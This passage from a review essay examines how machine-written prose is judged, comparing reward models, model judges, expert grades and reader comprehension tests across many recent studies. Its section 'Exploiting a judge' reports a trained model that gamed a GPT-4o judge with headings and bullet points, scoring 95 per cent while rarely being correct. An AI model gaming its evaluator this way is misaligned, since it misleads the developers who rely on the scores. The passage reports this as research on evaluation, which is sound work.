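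The final collection had 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. The best model judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the upvotes 73 per cent of the time. The best scalar and generative reward models trained on LitBench both reached 78 per cent. When Fein and colleagues trained the generative model to reason first, by imitating explanations from GPT-4.1, its accuracy fell to 72 per cent.

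The advantage shrank on machine-written stories. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then showed crowd workers the ones that their reward model ranked best and worst. The workers preferred the top-ranked story only 56.4 per cent of the time. This may be because stories by the same two language models were more alike than stories by different Reddit users. But developers mainly use reward models to choose between outputs of the same model, so the test on machine-written stories is more relevant.

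It is still unclear whether reasoning helps a reward model judge prose. *RMGAP* (2026), a test of how well reward models adapt to different preferences, found that a scalar model scored 67.7 per cent on writing and a generative one 62.4. The scalar model scored slightly higher on writing than on reasoning tasks, while the generative one scored lower on writing. These results, like LitBench's, are evidence against the idea that a model must write an explanation before it can judge prose.

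One possible reason is that training doesn't usually check the explanation. Li and colleagues point out that a verdict has only two possible values, so a poor critique will often lead to the right one by luck, and training then reinforces the poor critique. They had human critiques for 12,000 of their 60,000 training pairs. From these, a second model learned to list the points that a good critique of a particular pair should cover and to check the reward model's critique against the list. Its score for the critique was

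critique score = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + missing + 2 × wrong)

A critique that covers three points correctly, omits one and gets one wrong would score 6 / 9, or 0.67. The reward model got extra credit for this score only when its verdict was also right. The method improved accuracy on all seven benchmarks that Li and colleagues used. The two writing benchmarks, LitBench and the Arena part of the Writing Quality Benchmark, both use ordinary readers' votes, so the gains are weak evidence of agreement with experts.

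### Long texts and newer judges

Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested several of them as part of their work on LongJudgeBench, a collection of long texts with expert judgements. They showed each model 526 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench in both orders. A judge that chooses whichever text comes first is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it gets half credit for the pair. These scores can be used to calculate how often each judge was right when its verdict did not depend on the order.

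| Model judge | Accuracy | Pairs where the order changed the verdict | Accuracy on the other pairs (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55% |

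DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6 have similar overall accuracy for very different reasons. Swapping the order of the two texts changed DeepSeek's verdict on most pairs, but the verdicts that stayed the same were usually right. Kimi's verdicts changed much less often but were only slightly better than guessing. A developer could therefore run DeepSeek in both orders and ignore the verdicts that change, but this would leave most pairs undecided. The pairs with stable verdicts were probably also the easier ones.

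A rubric didn't help automated judges assess creative writing. Their average accuracy was 57.7 per cent without one and 57.8 per cent with one. On one set of research reports, where experts could specify more of what they wanted, a rubric raised accuracy from 55 to 71 per cent.

Even with reports, length and polish can hide a missing answer from an automated judge. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecules was uncertain. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens (units of text a little shorter than a word), but only a few sentences addressed the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87.

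Two studies from late summer 2026 also found large gaps between model judges and people. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), people compared 30 pairs of texts without knowing which model wrote them. A model judge's verdicts matched theirs in 40 per cent of cases on creative quality (kappa 0.08) and 63 per cent on whether the text had followed its instructions (kappa 0.54). The judge gave the same verdict on creative quality 83 per cent of the time when the order of the texts was swapped, so its disagreement with people wasn't mainly due to random choices. But only one person rated each pair, and another reader might have disagreed with that person too.

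*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how people and a model judged stories on 11 aspects of creativity. People rated human and machine-written stories about equally on nine aspects and slightly preferred the machine's on the other two. The model judge favoured the machine's stories much more strongly, and its scores differed significantly from people's on all 11. Neither the people nor the model saw author labels, so this bias is separate from the effect of being told who wrote a story.

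*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested whether model judges prefer machine prose because the training that turns a model into a chatbot makes it both write and prefer more predictable prose. Models at different stages of training compared stories by another family of models. Training made the models' own stories more predictable but barely changed their preferences as judges. A judge's preference for machine prose may therefore have some other cause, at least in the models tested.

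An automated judge's reliability on one task is a poor guide to its reliability on another. Bavaresco (2025) compared the judgements of 11 models with those of humans in 20 datasets and found that the models' reliability depended on the quality being judged, the expertise of the human judges, and whether a person or a model had written the text. Checking a judge on grammar in student essays therefore doesn't show how well it will assess the tone of a chatbot's emails.

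### Exploiting a judge

A model can score well by producing whatever a judge mistakes for quality. EQ-Bench's creative writing leaderboard depends entirely on a model judge. According to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, each model answers 32 prompts three times, and the judge scores the answers with a rubric and compares them in pairs. Surge AI compared EQ-Bench's grader, which it says is based on Claude 3.7, with its own expert writers and found agreement as low as 43 per cent.

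In one of its examples, a user asked for a short story about leaving high school for college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. The model then ranked second on EQ-Bench wrote a story with four metaphors in its first five sentences, including "a hound circling a tree, nose to bark, tail to the past". The story also continued long past college, until the narrator had a law degree and an ex-wife. Several experts all preferred a plainer story by Gemini 3 Flash, but the grader strongly preferred the first story on originality, writing quality, coherence and following instructions.

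The grader's criteria included avoiding "poetic overload" and verbosity, and it rated Gemini's story better on both. But the other story's metaphors seem to have helped it more on the remaining criteria than they hurt it on these two. Adding another warning about metaphors to the rubric might make little difference if the grader still counts them as signs of originality and good prose.

The grader also preferred Nova 2 Pro's break-up message, the one that used headings and numbered reasons and got the childcare arrangements wrong. It praised the message's "clear organization, transitions, and varied sentence structure". Those qualities are reasonable to want in an essay but out of place in an angry text message.

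Surge AI has an interest in this result because its Hemingway-bench leaderboard competes with EQ-Bench. It also chose the examples, which came from its own prompts rather than EQ-Bench's. The phrase "as low as 43 per cent" suggests that agreement was higher in other parts of the test. Without the number of comparisons or the rest of the results, the figure can't show how reliable EQ-Bench's ranking is overall. The examples are still convincing evidence of particular faults, since a story about starting college clearly shouldn't end years later. EQ-Bench's documentation warns that the judge is biased and that its preferences don't represent the user's.

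The German researcher Christoph Heilig also found that OpenAI's GPT models consistently gave higher ratings to pseudo-literary nonsense, even with reasoning turned on, according to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026). *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured several biases in five model judges. Style bias was by far the largest, at 0.76 to 0.92, while position bias was at most 0.04. The small position bias seems to contradict LongJudgeBench, but two of Soumik's three benchmarks consist mostly of short answers. A judge could also favour the first text in some pairs and the second in others, which would change many verdicts but leave little overall position bias.

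These weaknesses become more serious when a developer trains a model on the judge's verdicts, because training reinforces whatever scores well. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a small model trained to answer factual questions with GPT-4o as the judge. On a separate set of questions, its judged accuracy suddenly rose from about 5 to 95 per cent, but only 6.7 per cent of the answers GPT-4o marked correct contained the right answer. The model had learned to write answers with headings, bullet points, bold type and phrases such as "Key context:", and GPT-4o accepted them.

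This happened with only one combination of model and reward in the study, so it isn't inevitable. The researchers could confirm the problem by looking for the right answers in the text. But a developer who trains a model to write better stories has no list of right answers, and could mistake a sudden rise in scores for progress until someone reads the stories.

### Whose taste a judge learns

A judge's accuracy depends on whose preferences it is tested against. The expert-trained WQRM matched experts' preferences in the LAMP test set 72.6 per cent of the time, but it matched Arena votes only 51.0 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. o3 did better on Arena votes (59.6 per cent) than on LAMP (41.4 per cent). Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that Arena votes are broader and noisier than expert judgements. That would lower every judge's score, but o3 still did clearly better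 than chance on the votes, so they must contain some pattern that WQRM missed.

Factors other than prose may explain the pattern, since Arena users also vote on accuracy and usefulness, and many of the answers are much longer than the paragraphs WQRM was trained on. But taste alone can produce a large difference, as it did when experts and lay readers judged the same short imitations of famous authors.

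Two good automated judges can disagree with each other on nearly half of the pairs they compare. Suppose experts and ordinary readers prefer the same text in 60 per cent of pairs. One reward model matches the experts 75 per cent of the time, another matches the ordinary readers 75 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The two models would then agree on only 52.5 per cent of pairs, slightly more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Improving the models wouldn't remove the conflict, because the two groups themselves agree on only 60 per cent of pairs.

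The labels in LitBench and LAMP reward different qualities. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the LitBench pairs and found that popular stories often had a surprise twist or a clever joke. One winner, exactly 50 words long, describes a singer bowing to thunderous applause and then reveals that she is in the shower. LAMP's editors mostly changed phrasing and sentence structure and cut needless explanation. A model that had learned correctly from LitBench might score the shower story highly for its joke, while one that had learned correctly from LAMP might give it a lower score because "thunderous applause" is a cliché.

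Anyone testing a judge faces the same choice. EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* describes an earlier project in which a judge scored stories by 19 models on 36 criteria. One measure of the judge's performance was how closely its scores matched the models' Arena ratings. Surge AI instead compared EQ-Bench's later grader with professional writers. A judge could give the same verdicts in both tests and pass only the first.

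A company that makes bedtime stories should therefore test its judge on pairs of stories that parents have compared, and keep those pairs out of the training data. If the judge agrees with parents only half the time, its score of 74 per cent on a benchmark made up mostly of experts' choices won't help the company much.

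## Tests of whether readers understand more

A reader can find a text clear and still misunderstand it, but many studies of machine-written text do not test readers on its content. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 studies in which models had rewritten radiology reports for patients. Lay readers rated their own understanding on a five-point scale, averaging 2.16 for the originals and 4.04 for the rewritten versions. These ratings show only how well readers thought they understood the reports. The paper also estimates that 7.2 per cent of the rewritten reports contained errors, which a lay reader would probably not notice.

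### Texts that seem clearer

Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B write articles correcting false claims about COVID-19 that professional fact-checkers had already covered. Ninety-nine people then each compared five pairs of articles, one by a fact-checker and one by a model, without knowing that models were involved. They judged the model's article to be clearer in its language in 308 of the 495 comparisons (62 per cent), better at giving the necessary information in 307, and more persuasive in 306.

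Length doesn't explain the preference, because Zhou and colleagues chose human articles about as long as the models'. The typical human article was much longer, so the result applies only to short ones. Simpler language is also an unlikely explanation, since the models' articles generally had higher Flesch–Kincaid grades. Readers said they liked articles that started with the main point, stuck to it and stayed calm, and they found some of the human articles rambling or angry. Those are good reasons to prefer a text, but the three totals are so close that many people may have answered all three questions from a single impression.

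Zhou and colleagues did not check the articles for accuracy. They note that models sometimes cited incorrect or nonexistent sources, which still made the text look well supported. The models had also classified about 6 per cent of the false claims as true before writing about them, so a few articles may have defended a false claim clearly.

Experts can prefer a model's wording as well. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, asked 20 researchers in language technology to compare paragraphs from papers in their field with versions that GPT-3.5 had polished. Two researchers judged each of 200 pairs. On a scale from −2 to 2, they favoured the polished version by an average of 0.44 for clarity and 0.25 for excitement, but by only 0.12 for authenticity and 0.08 for trustworthiness. The original won in what Miletić and Falk describe as a substantial share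 of cases. For clarity, the average and spread of the scores suggest a share between a quarter and a third.

In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45 per cent of participants preferred research abstracts that a model had edited, compared with 27 or 28 per cent each for abstracts written entirely by people and abstracts written entirely by a model.

A simplified text can seem clearer even when it has lost part of its meaning. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, Im and Färber (2026) showed summaries of computer science papers to people from other scientific fields, alongside simplified versions by GPT-4o mini. The simplified version seemed easier to understand in 73 of 92 judgements, and the original sounded more natural in only 14. But one original says that a system uses "an arbitrary threshold" to sort translations into good and bad, and the simplified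 version calls this "a chosen limit". "Arbitrary" means that there was no particular reason for the value. Readers who see only the simplified version won't know that this information is missing, and may well favour that version.

### An early test with court rulings

*Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?* (2023) uses comprehension tests to compare programs that simplify text. A program scores higher when its readers answer more questions correctly. If readers are randomly assigned to different versions of a text and all answer the same questions, a clear difference in scores can be attributed to the texts.

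*Translating Legalese* (Ash, Kesari and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people understood summaries of US Supreme Court rulings. In July 2023, 120 people each read summaries of about five cases. Each summary was written either by legal professionals for the website Justia or by GPT-4 for readers aged about 12. People who read GPT-4's summary correctly identified the decision about 80 per cent of the time, roughly 11 percentage points more often than those who read Justia's. They also rated GPT-4's summaries as clearer, especially if they had no college degree.

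This was an easy test. The question about the decision had only two answers, such as whether the judges had favoured or opposed abortion rights, so a reader who guessed would be right half the time. The researchers had also told GPT-4 to persuade readers to agree with the ruling. A summary that argues for the winning side makes it easier to see who won, but won't necessarily help readers understand why some judges disagreed.

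Ash and colleagues accept that simple summaries can lose nuance. Their example is a summary of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against racial segregation in schools, which left out the evidence of segregation's psychological effects. Asking readers which side won would not reveal this kind of omission.

### Google's study of simplified texts

Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, ran a much larger test at Google, with 4,563 people and 31 short texts. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash simplified the texts, with instructions to keep all the information. Participants had no background in the subject they read about. After each text, they answered two five-option multiple-choice questions. Some could consult the text while answering, and others could not.

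When people could see the text, readers of the originals answered 44.3 per cent of the questions correctly and readers of the simplified versions 48.2 per cent, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 6.3). Without the text, scores fell by up to nine points in both groups, but the gain was still about four points. These scores are low, given that random guessing would score 20 per cent. Guidroz and colleagues suggest that paid participants may have hurried. If everyone who didn't know an answer guessed at random, the share who did know it with the text visible was about 30 per cent for the originals and 35 per cent for the simplified versions.

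| Subject | Questions | Change in correct answers, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 10 | +14.6 |
| Finance | 14 | +5.5 |
| Aerospace and computer science | 8 | +3.8 |
| Law | 10 | +3.5 |
| Biology and literature combined | 20 | about −2 (calculated) |
| All subjects | 62 | +3.9 |

The figure for biology and literature, which follows from the overall result and the results for the other four subjects, is small enough to be due to chance. The gain for biomedical papers has a margin of error of about six points either way. The other subjects had similar numbers of participants, so their gains may also be due to chance, although Guidroz and colleagues call those for finance, law and technology significant.

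Even the biomedical gain comes largely from three of the ten questions, which improved by 38, 28 and 28 points and account for nearly two-thirds of it. The largest improvement was on a question about what happens to the lungs in the disease CPFE. The original puts "gas exchange is impaired" at the end of a long, technical sentence. The simplified version is better written for these readers because it says in a sentence of its own that the lungs cannot exchange gases properly.

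Readers' impressions improved more consistently than their answers. Simplification raised perceived ease by 0.33 and confidence by 0.24 on five-point scales. Guidroz and colleagues report that confidence rose significantly in subjects including biology and literature, but the share of correct answers in those two subjects apparently did not rise. Asking readers only about their impressions would have made simplification look successful in both.

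### Model summaries against human ones

*Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4's summaries of biomedical abstracts with summaries people had already written for the public. This is a harder test than a comparison with the original papers, because most research papers are so hard for the public to read that almost any competent simplification should help. The study used 50 abstracts that had a human plain-language summary, and GPT-4 wrote six more summaries of each. Four prompts each stressed one quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness to the source), one asked for all four, and one gave no special criteria.

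The readers were 150 people without medical training, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They answered three multiple-choice questions about each summary, covering the study's purpose, methods and results. They also rated each summary from 1 to 5 on several qualities and, with the text hidden, wrote down what they remembered.

The ratings of GPT-4's six versions and the human summaries hardly differed. None of the six scored significantly higher on any quality, and only one scored significantly lower, on whether it gave enough background. Readability formulas scored all six as easier to read than the human summaries. Yet people answered significantly more of the questions correctly after reading the human summaries, a difference that a developer relying on ratings or formulas would have missed.

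People recalled about as much from either kind of summary, so the memory test did not confirm the human advantage. But the test counted the words a reader's account shared with the summary, so someone could score well by remembering phrases they hadn't understood.

Guo and colleagues also examined which measures predicted a reader's score on the questions. The table shows how many percentage points the score rose, on average, when a measure rose by one standard deviation. The last column covers only people who passed an attention check and didn't take an unusually short or long time.

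| Measure | What it is based on | All 1,346 responses | 459 more careful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness rating | The reader's opinion | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Background rating | The reader's opinion | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Simplicity rating | The reader's opinion | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| QAEval | Whether a program can find answers to set questions in the summary | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Chain coherence | How well each sentence follows from the topic and earlier sentences | 3.4 | 3.2 |
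| BERTScore | Similarity in meaning to a reference text | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| ROUGE | Wording shared with a reference text | 1.7 | −0.1 |
| BLEU | Wording shared with a reference text | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| SARI | Words kept, added and deleted in simplifying | −0.3 | −1.6 |

These relationships are weak. A gain of four points is about one more correct answer for every eight summaries read. Ratings partly indicated how well an individual reader had understood a summary, but the average ratings did not show that the human summaries worked better.

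Guo and colleagues conclude that automatic metrics fail to reflect human judgement. That is fair for ROUGE, BLEU and SARI, which mainly compare wording, but it understates how well QAEval worked. QAEval predicted readers' scores about as well as the readers' own ratings did. Because it checks whether the text contains the answers, this result may mean that some readers scored poorly because the summary left out information they needed.

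### Personalised summaries

*RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a summary works better when it responds to a reader's own questions. Fifty people without medical training each read three expert-written plain-language summaries of Cochrane reviews, which combine the evidence on medical treatments. For three other reviews, they asked a chatbot running GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it then wrote a new summary based on the conversation.

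Comprehension scores averaged 9.03 for the expert-written summaries and 9.83 for the personalised ones, apparently out of 12. The difference was 0.80 (interval 0.21 to 1.39). Twenty-seven people scored higher with the personalised summaries, 13 scored lower and 10 scored the same. Readers also rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities in the questionnaire, particularly for explaining unfamiliar ideas.

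The summaries may not have caused the improvement. Everyone read the expert-written ones first, so they had more practice by the time they reached the others. The conversation also gave them a second explanation of the topic and more time to think about it. In a better comparison, everyone would talk to the chatbot and then half of them would get the expert-written summary. The conversation may also have lowered a few people's scores. Among the five people whose scores fell most, some had chats that drifted into speculation or away from the main findings.

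Ratings did not predict comprehension in this study, with all correlations between −0.08 and 0.08. But with only 50 people, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.35, so this result doesn't contradict the weak relationships Guo and colleagues found.

Chan and colleagues measured the risks of personalisation separately, by having five models write summaries with and without information about the reader. When GPT-5.2 received a structured profile of the reader, it supplied 55 per cent of the requested explanations, up from 33 per cent. But medical literature supported only 51 per cent of the explanations it added, down from 64 per cent. The share of its other claims that matched the original abstract fell slightly, from 98 to 95 per cent. Qwen3-4B, a small model, introduced or reinforced bias about protected groups in 6.5 per cent of summaries when the profile was written as a first-person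 story, but GPT-5.2 never did.

GPT-5.2 was also the judge in these checks. It compared each added explanation with five short extracts from medical papers, so a true statement could fail because none of the extracts mentioned it. The fall in measured accuracy is still concerning, because the ordinary summaries were checked the same way. But nobody tested readers on these profile-based summaries, so the gain in understanding and the loss of accuracy were measured on different texts.

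### Why the results differ

The choice of comparison text explains much of the disagreement between these studies. *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification* (Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) compared five German medical documents, written by doctors for other professionals, with versions simplified by ChatGPT. For an MRI report, readers of the simplified version answered 80.3 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 53.7 per cent for readers of the original. That is a useful gain for patients who would otherwise get only the original, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT explains a scan better than a doctor writing for the patient.

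Human summaries for the public also vary in quality. *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) says that Cochrane's plain-language summaries are generally difficult to read and don't always follow Cochrane's guidelines. This may partly explain why GPT-5.2 did better against them than GPT-4 did against the human summaries in the earlier study, though GPT-5.2 is also a much newer model. Most of the other tests, even those published in 2026, used models from 2023 or 2024, and current models may explain things better.

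Readers' prior knowledge also matters. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (Bert, Rosset and colleagues, 2026) tested a hospital letter that GPT-4 had rewritten for patients. Among 341 Italian adults, the median comprehension score out of 5 was 4 for the rewritten letter and 2 for the original. The difference was larger for people without a healthcare background (3.5 versus 1) than for those with one (4 versus 3). The two letters scored almost the same on an Italian readability formula, so the formula would not have detected the improvement.

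A clear summary can score lower on a comprehension test than a clumsier one if it omits content that the test covers. Suppose a test has one four-option question each on a study's purpose, methods and results. Readers of a summary that explains the purpose and results perfectly but omits the methods will answer two questions correctly and have a one in four chance of guessing the third, for an average score of 75 per cent. A complete but clumsier summary whose readers answer each question correctly 80 per cent of the time will score higher. Whether it is the better summary depends on whether readers needed to know about the methods.

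The person or program that writes the questions therefore determines which omissions affect the scores. Google's researchers wrote theirs from the original texts, without seeing the simplified versions, so they couldn't tailor the questions to what Gemini had kept. Guo and colleagues had Llama 3 draft the questions and people check them, but they don't specify whether Llama 3 worked from the abstract or the human summary. If it was the summary, the test would have favoured the human version, because every answer would have been in it. Chan and colleagues made sure their questions could be answered from the expert-written summary, which makes the personalised summaries' higher scores more impressive.

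| Study | What the model's text competed with | Who wrote the questions | Understanding of the model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash and colleagues | Summaries by legal professionals | Researchers | Higher on the decision |
| Stephan and colleagues | Doctors' reports | Researchers | Higher |
| Bert and colleagues | A standard hospital letter | Researchers | Higher |
| Guidroz and colleagues | Original texts | Researchers, sometimes with ideas from Gemini | Slightly higher |
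| Guo and colleagues | Human plain-language summaries | Llama 3, checked by people | Lower |
| Chan and colleagues | Expert plain-language summaries | GPT-4o, selected by medical experts | Higher, after a chat |

### What the tests leave out

Participants in these studies answered questions only within minutes of reading. Even those in Google's study who couldn't look back at the text had just read it, so the results don't show how much people would remember a week later. That matters for readers such as patients, who may need to remember an instruction for months.

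Readers of the rewritten hospital letter were much more confident that they could follow its instructions without further help (median rating 4, compared with 2). But they were not significantly better at identifying the date of the follow-up appointment, which is one of the things a patient most needs to know. Patients who understand a letter also may not act on it, so to see whether it works, researchers would have to check whether patients turn up and take the right medicine.

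Most participants were also reading about someone else. People may read more carefully, or panic, when the diagnosis is their own. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* describes plans for two randomised trials that would give patients plain versions of their own documents, after a member of the study team checked each one for errors.

Average understanding can improve even when some readers understand less. In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, patients read a radiologist's report and then a summary of it. The share who identified the same main point as the radiologist rose from 60 to 74 per cent, but in 6 per cent of cases the patient's answer was worse after reading the summary. A clear text that gives a patient the wrong idea may do more harm than a confusing one,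 because a confused patient is more likely to ask for an explanation.

A test should record how confident people are in each answer and report how often they are confident and wrong. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanation of an earlier answer raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. Guo and colleagues found a similar mismatch between people's claimed and actual knowledge. Only 21 per cent of those who called themselves experts on a topic answered all three questions correctly, compared with 53 per cent of those who had never encountered it. Some of these self-described experts may have been clicking through, since they tended to spend less time on the task.

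Reading also takes time and effort, which a count of correct answers doesn't measure. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) used a program trained on eye-tracking data to predict reading times for 496 human articles and models' rewrites of them. The rewrites had slightly shorter predicted times overall because they had fewer words, but longer predicted times per word. Tests with actual readers could show whether they save time but understand less.

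Comprehension tests don't work well for fiction. In a multiple-choice test on the two Annie Ernaux imitations, readers would probably score higher on the version that explains the difference in class, because it states the answer, but both experts preferred the other version. Researchers could ask what readers inferred about the girl and her father, but a good story may support several answers, and people don't read stories only to understand them.

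### Measuring the same texts in three ways

No published study appears to have collected users' votes, expert grades and comprehension scores for the same texts. Chakrabarty and colleagues had experts and lay readers judge the same literary excerpts but didn't test comprehension. Guo and colleagues collected ratings and test scores from lay readers, but no grades from professional writers or editors.

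A study that collected all three could start with 40 documents people need to understand, such as leases, test results and benefit rules. Each would have four versions, one by a skilled human writer and three by different models. Before the versions were written, specialists and ordinary readers would agree on a list of what a reader of each document needs to know. Someone who never saw the versions would then write five questions from that list.

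Three separate groups would judge or read the texts:

- People who might need such a document would compare versions in pairs and vote, as Arena's users do.
- Professional editors would compare the same pairs, grade each version and mark unclear passages.
- Other readers would each see only one version of a document, answer the questions, say how sure they were and take the test again a week later.

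The people who vote can't also take the test, because they will have read more than one version. A fact-checker should also record which answers each version contains. If a version leaves out the repair clause in a lease, its readers will fail the question about repairs however well it is written. Reporting results separately for the questions a version doesn't answer would show whether its readers failed because of its content or its prose.

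The main result would be how often users preferred the version that readers understood better, and how often editors did. Each comparison should be between versions of the same document, because an easy topic could raise scores on every measure. Chance errors in the comprehension scores would pull both figures towards 50 per cent, so the analysis should give more weight to pairs whose scores differ more.

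The study could include model judges at little extra cost, but their scores may well not match the test results. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), explanations that model judges had rated highly gave learners no advantage over working without help, while short explanations by experts helped learners who had started with better scores.

The study would be large but feasible. Estimating each version's average score to within roughly five percentage points would take about 140 readers per version, if individual scores had a standard deviation of 30 points. For 160 versions, that is 22,400 readings, or about 3,700 people reading six texts each, which is fewer people than Google recruited. Editors would compare every pair of versions of each document, for a total of 240 pairs. With three editors per pair, at the $7.50 per comparison that Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their experts,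 this would cost $5,400. Full documents take longer to read than short literary excerpts, so the actual cost would be higher, but still small for a company that trains language models.
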